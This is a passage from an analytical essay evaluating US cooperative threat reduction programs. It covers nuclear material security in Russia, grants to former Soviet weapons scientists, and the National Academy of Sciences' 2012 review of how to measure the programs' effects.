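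Worse detection is hard to rule out as an explanation for the 31 years without a known kilogram-scale case. Border detectors and international reporting have improved since 1994, which should have brought more cases to light. But four of the five earlier cases ended with arrests inside Russia, and outsiders know of them because Russian officials disclosed them. If Russia stopped disclosing such arrests, the known rate would fall by four fifths, to one case in three years, without any change in the number of thefts. The chance of 31 years without a known case would still be about 1 in 30,000, so even total Russian secrecy seems insufficient to explain the absence. However, this calculation uses a rate based on the Prague case alone, and one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

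Thefts of large amounts most likely became much rarer, partly because of the upgrades, which probably helped more after 2000 than before. The better evidence for their effect is that they fixed the weaknesses thieves had exploited. The lack of reported thefts adds little, because it would have been the same if Russia had not upgraded security and had only started paying its engineers on time.

### Project Sapphire

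This reasoning is unnecessary where the material is gone. In 1994, about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, left over from a Soviet program to fuel submarines, sat in a warehouse at the Ulba metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, with poor records and security. By GAO's rule of thumb, it was enough for 24 bombs. It was also more than 40 times the amount of uranium in all the kilogram-scale cases of 1992 to 1994 combined.

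Russian officials did not want the uranium back, and some called it waste. Kazakhstan agreed to let the United States take it in an operation called Project Sapphire. A team of 31 Americans worked 12-hour days from mid-October to November 11, moving the uranium from 1,032 containers into 448 shipping containers. Military transport planes flew it to the United States, and the Clinton administration announced the operation on November 23. Kazakhstan received compensation that one of its senior officials valued at about $30 million, including medical equipment, computers and vehicles.

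The compensation comes to about $50,000 per kilogram, not counting the cost of the planes and the team. The $481 million spent on upgrades by 2000 comes to a little over $10,000 per kilogram protected, so removal looks about five times as expensive on this crude measure. But the upgrades needed maintenance for as long as the material stayed where it was, and a single dishonest guard could defeat them. Removing the uranium meant that it could no longer be stolen from Ulba, however badly the plant was run.

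The output here is very close to the outcome, as it is with a destroyed missile in Ukraine. Additionality also looks strong. Russia had declined the uranium and Kazakhstan lacked the facilities to deal with it, so without the program it would probably have stayed in the warehouse for years. Nobody knows whether anyone would have tried to steal it, and some of the risk moved with the uranium to a much better guarded American site.

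Other countries have since given up their stocks. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*, Nunn said that 52 countries had weapons-usable material in 1992. NTI now counts 22 with at least a kilogram. The number of countries is a better measure than the number of fences, since thieves can't steal material from a country that has none, but it counts Russia, with hundreds of tonnes, the same as a country with one kilogram. Removal was never realistic for Russia, which intended to keep its weapons material.

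### When the Americans left

Russia ended nearly all nuclear security cooperation with the United States in December 2014, after its invasion of Ukraine and the American sanctions that followed. Some projects continued until their contracts expired. The Energy Department had planned to help Russia maintain the security systems until January 2018. Since the break, American law has largely barred new spending on the work.

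The United States supplied money and experts for two decades and then withdrew them. This provides a rough test of whether they had been preventing thefts, because if they had, thefts should have increased afterward. No kilogram-scale case has come to light from 2015 to 2025. A return to the conditions of 1992 to 1994 would have produced about 18 known cases over those 11 years, so the absence of any is strong evidence against such a return.

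Eleven years without a known theft is weak evidence against a less dramatic increase in danger. If known thefts occurred at a rate of about 0.27 a year, or one every three and a half to four years, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one in that time. If they occurred once every ten years, there would be a one in three chance of seeing none. A serious increase in danger could easily have been missed, especially since the Americans who might have noticed it had gone home.

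The withdrawal also left in place the fences, cameras and portal monitors, along with the people the Energy Department had trained. A sensor may work for years without spare parts before it fails. Russia could also pay its guards in 2015, which it often could not do in 1995. If thefts stay rare, the upgrades may have lasted, or Russia may no longer have needed American help. So far, Russian security seems not to have collapsed quickly without American money, but that does not show what would have happened if the upgrades had never been installed.

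Most of what is known about the sites comes from people who used to visit them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) drew on interviews with American officials, staff of the national laboratories that had done the work, and outside experts. Russia refused to let the auditors interview its officials or anyone at the sites. The interviewees said that Russia had improved some regulations and was funding security, though probably not enough to replace the American funding. The outside experts thought that the sites had probably maintained their defenses against intruders but were unlikely to be doing enough against insiders.

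This judgment is plausible, because a site director will notice a broken fence more easily than a sloppy inventory, but it was made from a distance. The program also never reached some of the most important places, major facilities in three closed cities that had produced material for weapons. Even a perfect record at the 25 sites where the Energy Department was still working in 2010 would not cover them.

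### How NTI scores security now

Because inspectors are shut out, the main public assessment is an index from NTI. It scores countries on the amount of material they hold, their security rules, their international commitments, their regulators, and dangers such as corruption and armed conflict. Its researchers use public information, so they can establish that a country requires background checks, but not that anyone at a particular plant carries them out.

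Russia's scores for 2023 show the limits of this method. On a scale where 100 is best, NTI (2023) gave Russia 90 for control and accounting of material, 64 for preventing insider threats, 60 for physical protection at sites and 50 for security culture. All four scores were unchanged from 2020. The written rules may well have stayed the same over those three years, but the experts GAO had interviewed were most worried about whether staff followed them.

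In the edition of its index published on September 15, 2026, NTI (2026) reports a dramatic deterioration in both Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended international cooperation and is producing more weapons-usable material. The American score had the largest drop of any country between two editions since the index began. NTI attributes this chiefly to the weakening independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear sites. The United States has also suspended international cooperation. NTI changed some of its questions for 2026 and recalculated older scores to match, so the figures published in 2023 are not directly comparable with the new ones.

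These declines are bad news, but they don't show that security has failed at any site or that material is missing. The commission does not oversee the weapons sites where the United States keeps most of its weapons-usable material, so its loss of independence has little direct effect on security there. Russia's extra production bears more directly on the risk of theft, because every new kilogram needs guarding. The end of cooperation mainly removes a source of help and information.

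The index is more informative about particular gaps. NTI (2026) notes that insiders were involved in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Yet of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 26 require employees to report suspicious behavior by their colleagues. Such a rule costs far less than a fence, and it addresses insider theft like Smirnov's at Luch. But a government can pass the rule quickly, and NTI would have no way of knowing whether any employee had ever made a report.

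## Did paying weapons scientists keep them from working for other states?

A careful inventory can reveal that uranium is missing from a plant, but nothing goes missing when a physicist explains bomb design to a foreign government. The programs for weapons scientists therefore tried to change the scientists' motives. They paid for civilian research at home, on the theory that a scientist with a decent income would turn down an offer from Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

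Some evidence supports the theory that paying weapons scientists made them less likely to work for other states. In one survey, scientists with Western grants were about half as likely as others to say they would consider such work, and a study of similar grants found that the money kept people in science. Nobody has measured whether grants reduced the number who actually helped other states.

### How the science centers worked

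A 1992 agreement created the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, and a 1993 agreement created a sister center in Kiev. By the end of 2000, the United States had funded 590 projects through the two centers, employing about 9,700 senior weapons scientists, according to a 2001 GAO audit. Their work included cancer drugs, reactor safety and pollution cleanup.

A team of scientists first sent its proposal to its own government, which had to approve it and certify the senior members' weapons experience. The center then forwarded it to Washington. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments checked it for conflicts with American policy and for hidden military uses, and American scientists judged its merit. The reviewers rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also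 recommended against projects in which fewer than half the scientists were senior weapons scientists. Before a March 2001 meeting, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals and found that 92 met its criteria, but funded only 31.

The centers paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax free and directly into their bank accounts, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Few of the scientists worked on the projects full time, which the centers defined as 220 days a year.

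| Days worked on American-funded projects in 2000 | Senior scientists | Share | Most they could earn at $21 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 | 3,156 | 48% | $1,050 |
| 51 to 100 | 1,773 | 27% | $2,100 |
| 101 to 150 | 961 | 15% | $3,150 |
| 151 to 200 | 447 | 7% | $4,200 |
| 200 or more | 207 | 3% | $4,620 |

Auditors could check timesheets, interview scientists and inspect results, but they had no right to ask what scientists did on days the program didn't pay for. The agreements did not forbid scientists from continuing to work on Russia's own nuclear weapons. Officials at the Kiev center said the worst violation they had found was by a scientist who charged for time spent in the hospital and paid the money back. These checks confirmed only that scientists did the research they were paid for.

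Even a part-time grant could relieve a family's poverty, which weakens the objection that scientists spent few hours on the program's projects. Fifty days on a project paid about $1,050, while an average Russian worker earned about $880 in 220 days. But the grant left the scientist plenty of time to work for another employer.

The State Department did not know what share of the weapons scientists it had reached. Estimates of the number of senior scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so the 9,700 it had reached were between 13 and 32 percent of the total. It had not reached some of the most worrying scientists, because four biological weapons institutes under the Russian Defense Ministry had never submitted a proposal.

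### The Energy Department's count

The Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention program began in 1994. It paired former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories and, increasingly, with American companies that had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind. The department hoped to supplement scientists' salaries at first and create lasting private jobs later. From 1998 to 2006, the department also ran the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which tried to bring civilian work to Russia's closed nuclear cities but did not pay scientists directly.

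Johnson told the Senate in 2000 that nobody could determine how these programs affected scientists' willingness to sell their skills. He also reported that the Energy Department did not even know how many scientists were receiving its money, or whether it was reaching the people and institutes with the most important weapons skills. Better records could have fixed the second problem, but they would not have revealed scientists' motives.

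Seven years later the department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and to have helped create 2,790 private jobs. GAO examined the payment records of 97 projects with 6,453 participants and found that 54 percent had not claimed any weapons experience. Those people had received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out. GAO also found that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union dissolved.

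The 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole program, because GAO did not choose the projects at random. Some participants may also have kept quiet about secret work. Laboratory officials gave that explanation for one project, in which an earlier audit had found that 90 percent of participants lacked weapons experience. But GAO found that nobody had prevented those scientists from declaring such experience on their payment forms.

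Officials at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued that age and experience should not matter because older scientists pass their expertise on to younger ones. That is a fair argument for paying a young physicist who works beside bomb designers, but it doesn't justify a $250,000 microorganism project whose Russian leader told GAO's auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The Energy Department canceled that project the same month.

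The job figures were no better. Nearly a third of the 2,790 jobs were part time. One Russian institute had reported 350 jobs but could confirm no more than 160 people, most of them part time. An official at a large American company had estimated its job total by dividing its spending at the institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer. The silos on the scorecard were real, even if it was doubtful who deserved credit for them, but the Energy Department's count of scientists may have included people who had never worked on a weapon.

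The State Department kept better track of whom it paid, but it also measured mainly its own activity. A 2004 White House review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, lists targets such as the number of institutes taking part and the number that no longer needed aid. It credits the program with helping to keep weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, citing only the department's own planning documents as evidence. It also says the department needed to do more to find out whether scientists stayed in peaceful work.

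### Asking the scientists

Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, tried to measure the programs' effect on scientists' intentions. In a PONARS Eurasia policy memo, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, they wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programs worked. For a survey commissioned by the State Department, they asked 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003 whether they would consider a one-year job in their own profession in Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea. About a fifth said they would (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*).

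Half of the scientists had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied and been turned down, and 38 percent had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes a December 2004 lecture in which Ball reported that 12 percent of the Western grant recipients were willing to consider working for another state, against 25 percent of the other scientists. Recipients were also less willing than scientists who had only Russian grants, so having a grant of any kind does not fully explain the gap.

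The gap of 13 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. For two random groups of 301 people, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the sample came from only 20 institutes and colleagues at the same institute tend to resemble one another.

The published percentages do not quite fit together. Ball put the overall share of willing scientists at 21 percent, but 12 percent of grant recipients and 25 percent of an equal number of non-recipients average only 18.5 percent. If the 12 and 21 percent figures are both right, about 30 percent of scientists without Western grants should have been willing, a gap of 18 points. Weighting or missing answers might explain the discrepancy, but recipients were much less willing than the rest whichever figure is used.

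### Did the grants cause the difference?

The grant recipients were not a random sample of scientists. Ball found that older scientists, women and people in or near Moscow were less willing to work in the four countries. If more of the grants went to such people, recipients would have seemed less willing than other scientists even if the grants had no effect.

Statistical controls can account for recorded traits such as age, sex and location by comparing, say, older men in Moscow with and without grants, but they can't account for traits that nobody recorded. For example, a scientist with good English and friends at a German university was more likely to win a Western grant, and also had better options than working for North Korea.

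The selection process may itself have produced part of the gap. State Department officials watched for proposals from institutes that were working with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields, and treated them as contrary to American policy. A scientist could therefore have been denied a grant for already having contacts in Iran. In the survey, that person would count as evidence that scientists without grants were more willing to go.

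The survey could also understate the benefit of the grants, because the science centers favored the people and institutes that worried American officials most, and those people may have been more tempted to work for other states. But scientists who had done weapons research were neither more nor less willing to do so than the others, so choosing people for their weapons experience probably did not distort the comparison much. That finding is unwelcome for the program, since scientists with dangerous knowledge were apparently no more reluctant to take it abroad.

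The most informative comparison would be between recipients and rejected applicants, since both groups had sought Western grants. Ball's figure of 25 percent combines rejected applicants with scientists who never applied. There were only about 72 rejected applicants, so an estimate for them alone would have a margin of error of about 10 points. They are also an imperfect comparison group, because reviewers had judged their proposals less deserving.

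Respondents also had reasons to misreport their views. The National Academy of Sciences cited the survey as a possible model for measuring attitudes, but warned that people who volunteer for a survey may be unusual and that respondents may say what they think is expected. A scientist supported by Western grants had reason to hide any interest in working for North Korea from Western researchers. One still hoping for a grant might exaggerate that interest, thinking it would keep the funding going. Both incentives would widen the measured gap between scientists with grants and those without.

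The survey is decent evidence that grants made scientists less willing to go to work for other states, because it would take a good deal of bias to explain away a 13-point gap. But bias could explain part of the gap, so I would not attribute all 13 points to the money or rely on the survey for the size of the effect.

### From willingness to conduct

Scientists who said they would consider a job abroad would not necessarily have taken one, or worked on weapons if they had. If a fifth of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists had been willing to go, they would have numbered 6,000 to 15,000, far more than anyone has suggested went. A willing scientist still needed an employer, a visa and a family prepared to move. The survey also asked about work in the scientist's own profession, which could include civilian jobs such as teaching physics in Damascus.

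In other ways the question was too narrow, because a scientist can sell knowledge without leaving home. Someone who would never move to Iran might answer an Iranian colleague's questions for a fee. The sample also left out the people who caused the most worry in 1991, because the Ministry of Atomic Energy refused the researchers access to its institutes.

Focus groups with nuclear physicists fill a little of that gap. According to *From Crisis to Transition*, a Lawrence Livermore study, the physicists still complained about low pay and lack of respect, but it had become possible to earn a decent living in science. The study credits foreign grants, Russian grants and steadier state funding. Western help and Russia's own recovery coincided here, as they did for the guards at nuclear sites.

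### A better comparison from the Soros grants

The financier George Soros created the International Science Foundation in December 1992 to rescue Soviet science. A few months later it began giving individual scientists $500 in cash, about a year's salary at the time. To pay people quickly, the foundation used a simple rule instead of a long review. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three papers in leading journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions, such as having earned no more than $1,000 in 1992.

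*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used that rule to construct a comparison group. Scientists needed three papers to be eligible for the money, but those with two were probably similar in talent, ambition and foreign contacts. The papers had already appeared when the foundation announced the program, so nobody could rush out another one to qualify. If the two groups' later careers differ sharply at the threshold, the grant is the most likely reason.

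Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of scientists just below the threshold stayed in science and 76 percent of those just above it did. If 60 percent of those above the threshold took the grant and nobody below it did, the grant's effect on that 60 percent must account for the whole 6-point difference. The grant therefore raised its recipients' chance of staying by 10 percentage points (6 divided by 0.6).

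A weakness of this method is that scientists with three papers had published 50% more than those with two, and slightly more productive scientists might have stayed anyway. Ganguli therefore also compared how each group changed over time. This removes any constant difference between the groups, such as eligible scientists always having published more, and leaves only changes that coincided with the grant.

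*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) covers a program that gave $500 grants to more than 28,000 scientists. Among scientists near the eligibility threshold, the grants more than doubled publications and led significantly more to stay in science, and the effects lasted. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2011, the effect on staying in science was strongest outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other ways to earn a living. The grants also seem to have reduced emigration, but only among scientists in Moscow.

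A separate $1,000 grant for the top scientists' research teams seems to have made emigration easier. Ganguli argues that this happened because the grant kept the leaders publishing, which kept them attractive to employers abroad.

Ganguli's study is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the survey, but it measures a different outcome. Ganguli tracked scientists through a database of papers and the addresses printed on them. A chemist who joined a secret weapons program in another country would have stopped publishing, but so would one who left science to open a shop in Russia, so the database can't be used to distinguish the two. In addition, the grants went to basic researchers, most of whom worked outside the weapons institutes.

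The result also concerns payments made in 1993, when $500 was a year's income, so it gives less support for paying scientists later. By 2007, when GAO visited the Energy Department's partners, one Ukrainian institute had a marble foyer and a fine art collection. A senior Russian atomic energy official told the auditors that Russia's scientists no longer posed a proliferation risk. The Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 institutes that the State Department considered able to manage without American aid.

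### Keeping the institutes alive

Grants that kept weapons scientists at their institutes also helped keep those institutes open. Reviewers of science center proposals weighed the risk that a project would sustain a weapons institute that might otherwise have shrunk. One critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought that supporting such institutes had probably undone whatever good the Moscow center did. A defender replied that the United States and Russia were not on the verge of war, and that Russia's military institutes threatened the United States far less than the programs of Iran and North Korea did. That reply has been less persuasive since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

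Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, noted that some facilities aided by the Energy Department also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Some members of Congress asked whether the United States was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear program. The overlap shows that an institute could take American money and also work for Iran, though this work was for a power plant rather than a weapons program.

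### Scientists who offered or gave help

Few cases are well documented. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of the Soviet biological weapons institute at Obolensk, wrote in his 1995 memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. His account, retold in *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology), is evidence of an offer but not of any transfer of knowledge. It supports the theory behind the grants, since he gave lack of work as his reason. The same article reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries that might want such weapons.

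By the late 1990s, institutes in the former Soviet Union were also spreading knowledge by training foreigners. Parrish and Robinson (2000) described this as a shift away from emigration. In July 1998, the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg on national security grounds. Salary grants to individual scientists do little to stop universities from selling this kind of training.

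The best-known case of direct help also involves Iran. In November 2011 the IAEA reported strong indications that a foreign expert had assisted Iran's work on a system for detonating high explosives, which a nuclear weapon needs. The expert had reportedly spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons program, and was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny diamonds with explosives. News organizations identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Danilenko denied helping a weapons program.

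If one expert can make that much difference, the value of the grants depends on how rare the expertise is. The following estimates assume that the survey's figures are right, that the grants caused the whole gap, and that each scientist decides independently. In a specialty with 100 experts, a foreign government could almost certainly find a willing one whether or not they all had grants. With ten experts, giving them all grants would cut the chance that at least one was willing from 94 to 72 percent, and with three experts, from 58 to 32 percent. Grants would do the most good among people with the rarest weapons skills, but the Energy Department could not say whether it was paying them.

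## What did the official review of the program's metrics conclude?

In October 2009 Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop measures of what the Nunn-Lugar program achieved, and arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to review them. An Academy committee concluded in 2012 that the department had reasonable measures for destroying and consolidating weapons. The department had only a starting point for measuring its newer work, which trained and equipped other countries to detect disease outbreaks and stop smugglers. The committee proposed a more orderly way of choosing measures, but accepted that nobody could trace the absence of an attack to a particular project.

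### Why Congress asked

The scorecard suited the work of dismantling missiles. By 2009 the program was also paying for laboratories, border equipment and training, which officials called capacity building. The scorecard suited this work less well, because training an epidemiologist reduces the danger only if that person stays in the job, notices an outbreak and reports it.

The biological program attracted the most doubt. According to the National Academy of Sciences, it began by moving former Soviet weapons scientists into civilian work and later expanded to biologists in Central Asia, Africa and India who had no weapons background. Skeptics told the committee that this was not a defense mission. The Defense Department replied that the ability to make dangerous agents had already spread around the world, so people's intentions now mattered more. It said Americans could learn about those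 intentions only from scientists they knew and trusted. Managers and the members of Congress who controlled the funding also wanted timely evidence that the money was well spent.

Better metrics could help answer the question about money, but they would hardly help with the question about the mission. A skeptic could accept every figure on improved laboratories and still want another department to pay for them. The committee made much the same point and declined to judge whether the work belonged in the defense budget.

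The law, printed in the US Code as *Metrics for the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012), required metrics for the "impact and effectiveness" of the program's work against the spread of weapons, materials and expertise. It gave the Department of Defense 270 days to describe them to Congress. The Academy would then review the metrics for no more than $1 million, and the Secretary of Defense would have 90 days to tell Congress how the department would act on the findings. The department delivered its report in September 2010, more than a month late. The committee found it "refreshingly brief" but noticed that it had no author's name, agency seal or document number.

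### What the Defense Department chose to count

| Program | Main measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, bombers and submarines | The existing scorecard | No new measures |
| Chemical weapons | Nerve agent destroyed, and time the plant stood idle | 1,461.8 tonnes from 532,806 munitions by August 3, 2010 |
| Nuclear weapons security | Storage sites upgraded, railcars supplied, people trained | 24 sites |
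| Border security | Miles of land and sea border improved, ports of entry improved, people trained | Running totals, updated every year |
| Biological threats | 49 indicators of safety, security and disease detection | 70 percent of trained safety officers still proficient after 6, 12 and 18 months |

For chemical weapons, the department considered tracking its spending on technical advice to the Russian plant at Shchuch'ye, but rejected the idea because it would spend the money whether or not the advice fixed anything. Instead, it tracked the destruction of nerve agent and the
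percentage of capacity the plant achieved. The plant reached 54 percent, against a minimum of 26 and a goal of 44. Both are good measures of the plant's performance, but Russians ran the plant, and the department had no estimate of how it would have performed without American engineers.

The count of nuclear storage sites had a different weakness. The Defense Department had finished all the upgrades it had agreed with Russia, so the number would stay at 24 even if the upgrades fell into disrepair. To find out whether Russia was maintaining the sites, the Defense and Energy Departments drew up eight principles. The Defense Department did not yet have metrics for two of them, which concerned whether Russia tested its own security and whether staff followed procedures, and it warned that it might be unable to check these itself. For three others, it proposed to record whether a working technical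 library existed. Its contractors trained Russian instructors away from the sites, and its staff never saw the donated railcars in use.

In its report, which the National Academy of Sciences reprinted, the department admitted it was "unable to show quantitatively that proliferation has, in fact, been prevented". It also warned that counting new laboratories could tempt managers to build more of them when the existing ones needed better-trained staff.

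### Which measures to prefer

The National Academy of Sciences sorted metrics into six categories. The examples of them below are for a border crossing where the United States has installed radiation detectors.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Resources provided | Detectors delivered |
| Process | How people carry out the work | Share of alarms that guards investigate by the rules |
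| Environmental | Conditions outside the managers' control | Amount of smuggling in the region |
| Output | What the work produces | Share of hidden test sources that guards find |
| Value | Progress toward the real objective | Lower chance that bomb material gets through |
| Benefit-cost | Value compared with its cost | Cut in that chance per million dollars |

The committee treated delivered equipment as an input because a detector is only one part of a country's ability to stop smugglers. The American program that bought the detector counts it as an output, so a manager can truthfully report good output when the partner country has received only inputs.

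The committee also preferred direct measures to proxies and natural scales to constructed ones. Natural scales use units that people already understand, such as tonnes, while constructed scales, such as five-star ratings, have to be designed.

| Preference | Type | Threat reduction example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, natural | Silos destroyed | Does not show whether the owner would have destroyed them anyway |
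| 2 | Direct, constructed | Five-level rating of how securely a laboratory keeps its pathogens | Depends on the raters' judgment |
| 3 | Proxy, natural | Border guards trained | Guards may not use the training |
| 4 | Proxy, constructed | Rating of a country's laboratory safety laws | Staff may ignore good laws |

The committee sensibly preferred a rough judgment of what mattered to an exact count of something else, but constructed scales can also be flawed. From 2004 the US Border Patrol rated stretches of border on five levels, from "controlled" down to "remote/low activity". On the border with Mexico it rated 129 miles as controlled and 744 as "managed", the next level down. The other 1,120 miles fell below the standard. The levels combined the equipment in place with the chance of catching someone, so more cameras could raise a rating without more arrests. By 2011 the Border Patrol's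 chief was calling the measure outdated.

The ranking does not consider whether the program's results would have happened without it, so it leaves GAO's 1994 objection unanswered. The committee did not examine the missile program, because the department had kept the scorecard for it.

### Measuring what does not happen

The committee listed several things that metrics cannot do, such as make up for a bad strategy or explain why a trend has changed direction. It also wrote that "metrics cannot measure something that does not happen" and that deterrence and some kinds of prevention are in a sense unknowable.

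The review proposed working from a model of how the bad event would happen. The government always has such a model, even if it is unwritten, because it could not choose projects without one. Suppose officials think a biological attack would begin when a laboratory worker takes a dangerous strain, leaves unnoticed and carries it across a border. They could then track a proxy for each step: the number of laboratories that keep such strains, the accuracy of their inventories, and the share of test packages that border guards find. If every proxy improves, the attack should become harder.

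That conclusion is only as reliable as the model. If the model includes only thieves from outside, a site can score well on doors and locks and still be vulnerable to an insider like Smirnov. Critics can spot the missing insider if the model is written down, which is a good reason to require a written one.

The department's count of border miles depended on an especially doubtful model. The National Academy of Sciences objected that some miles are far more dangerous than others and that smugglers look for the weakest place. Suppose a border has 100 equal stretches, and guards catch 10 percent of smugglers on an unimproved stretch and 80 percent on an improved one. Once 90 stretches have been improved, guards will catch 73 percent of smugglers who cross at random, but still only 10 percent of those who know which ten stretches are unimproved. In practice the program was better than its metric,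 because American and Ukrainian officials ranked the border by risk and started with the most dangerous part.

Counting arrests or seizures instead raises the same difficulty as counting nuclear thefts. The US Border Patrol caught 1.7 million people in 2000 and 463,362 in 2010. The committee thought it reasonable to read this as an improvement, but a recession, new smuggling tactics and the fear of arrest could all have contributed to the drop. Nuclear smuggling is so rare that border services judge themselves by their seizures of ordinary contraband. The committee believed a strong case could be made for counting Ukraine's seizure of smuggled frozen chicken legs as a success for a program against nuclear weapons. The seizure shows that guards are searching trucks, but it is weak evidence that they would find a few kilograms of uranium, which would fit in a bag.

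### Could the program have run trials?

Development agencies sometimes test aid by giving it to randomly chosen communities and comparing them with communities that didn't receive it. Another Academy committee had recommended randomized studies in 2008, among other methods, for American programs that promote democracy. The 2012 committee rejected that approach for Nunn-Lugar. It argued that there were too few projects for meaningful control groups, and that politics, budgets and objectives kept changing. It also preferred methods the Defense Department already knew, a practical consideration that doesn't count against trials themselves.

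Thefts and attacks are too rare for a trial, even with many sites. The Energy Department planned to secure 210 buildings in Russia. If it had upgraded a random half of them first, and the upgrades had stopped every theft, an evaluator might have needed to see five thefts, all from the buildings still waiting, to be fairly confident that the upgrades worked. If the upgrades were useless, all five would come from those buildings by chance only once in 32 times. Seeing five thefts from the waiting half would take six years at the rate of known thefts from 1992 to 1994, assuming that all of those came from the 210 buildings. At one known theft every ten years across all 210 buildings, it would take a century.

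The argument is much weaker when the thing being measured is a site's ability to stop a thief, because testers can try to break into every site. The Defense Department upgraded 24 warhead storage sites. If it had chosen the first 12 by lot, testers could have tried to break into all 24 once those 12 were finished. Guards might have stopped them at 9 of the 12 upgraded sites and 3 of the 12 still waiting, for example. If the upgrades made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favor would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. No site would have had to go unprotected for the sake of the trial, since crews could not work everywhere at once. The department could still have upgraded the most dangerous sites first and drawn lots only among similar ones.

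A comparison group is useful when conditions are changing, provided that the changes affect both groups. Suppose the upgraded sites went from stopping 30 percent of testers to stopping 70 percent, while the waiting sites went from 30 to 50 percent because Russia had begun paying its guards on time. Judged against the baseline alone, the upgrades would appear to have added 40 percentage points, but subtracting the waiting sites' 20-point gain reduces the estimate to 20.

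The committee's worry about changing objectives is more serious, because a trial needs the same aid and the same measures throughout. In Ukraine, the department dropped a plan for a new central laboratory because it was too expensive, and proposed upgrading an existing one. A metric for progress on the new building would have shown no progress, even though the country might get a working laboratory sooner. But an evaluator who measured how quickly Ukraine could diagnose a dangerous disease could have kept that measure after the change.

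In Russia, secrecy was probably a bigger obstacle to a trial than the number of sites. Russia did not allow Americans into the storage sites even to train staff, so it would have had to run the tests itself and share the results. The biological program had better access in some countries, especially Georgia, and by 2013 it had secured 47 laboratories. Staggered upgrades with tests before and after could have worked there. The tests would have measured how much better laboratories became at handling a theft or an outbreak, but not how many attacks the program prevented.

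### What was wrong with the department's list

The committee's main complaint was that the department had not explained how its activities reduced a threat to the United States. It gave the example of better tracking of respiratory disease in East Africa. There may be a good argument that this protects Americans, but the department's report did not make it, so readers could not tell whether the metric measured the right thing.

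The department also mixed measures for running a project with measures of what the program achieved. An engineer can use a plant's idle hours to plan repairs, but a member of Congress needs to know how much of the danger remains. The biological program's 49 indicators all counted equally, so having a written plan for pandemic influenza counted as much as locking up the pathogens.

The committee sorted those 49 indicators as follows:

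- 2 concerned the partner country's budget;
- 20 recorded whether laws, plans and procedures existed;
- 23 could be tested only if an outbreak occurred;
- 4 measured an outcome directly, and one of these was a duplicate.

A country with no outbreaks might have no way to show that it met the 23 conditional indicators. The committee thought about 11 metrics would be enough. It also noted that the biological program had no metric for comparing benefits with costs, and none for the political or economic conditions that might determine whether a laboratory stayed open after the Americans left.

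The National Academy of Sciences also criticized the department for measuring only the projects it paid for. As with the scorecard's percentages, a project could reach its goal while most of the danger remained. The depot served by the Shchuch'ye plant, for example, held only about one seventh of the Russian chemical weapons awaiting destruction. Likewise, the number of improved border crossings means little without the number that needed improving. The Academy wanted Congress to see the whole threat, partly so that Congress could decide which projects to pay for next.

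The committee's own proposals had gaps. It thought cooperation between American agencies was important enough to measure, but could not devise anything better than a checklist. To measure trust between scientists, it suggested surveys and observing behavior, such as whether a scientist contacts foreign colleagues when a strange infection appears.

### Eight steps and an outside test

The committee set out this order of work for new partner countries:

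1. State the American program's objectives and the threat each one addresses.
2. Agree with the partner country on objectives for the joint work. They need not be identical to the American ones, but they must be compatible.
3. Identify the capabilities needed to reach them.
4. Set objectives for each capability.
5. Choose metrics with the partner at the start, and agree on a baseline, milestones and what would count as success.
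6. Build the metrics into the work, with exercises where they are useful.
7. Evaluate the results independently and again together with the partner.
8. Use the findings in later decisions, and revise the metrics if the objectives change.

Much of this is ordinary good management, but the order of the steps matters. The department had tended to start with what it could count. Someone who starts with the threat may find that the most useful measure is not among the available data, and can then arrange to collect it before the work begins, while there is still time to record a baseline.

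In the seventh step, "independently" means that Americans evaluate the results without the partner, which would not make the evaluation independent of the American agency running the program. Elsewhere the committee went further, saying that ideally people outside the groups being tested would design the exercises and evaluators would make some visits unannounced.

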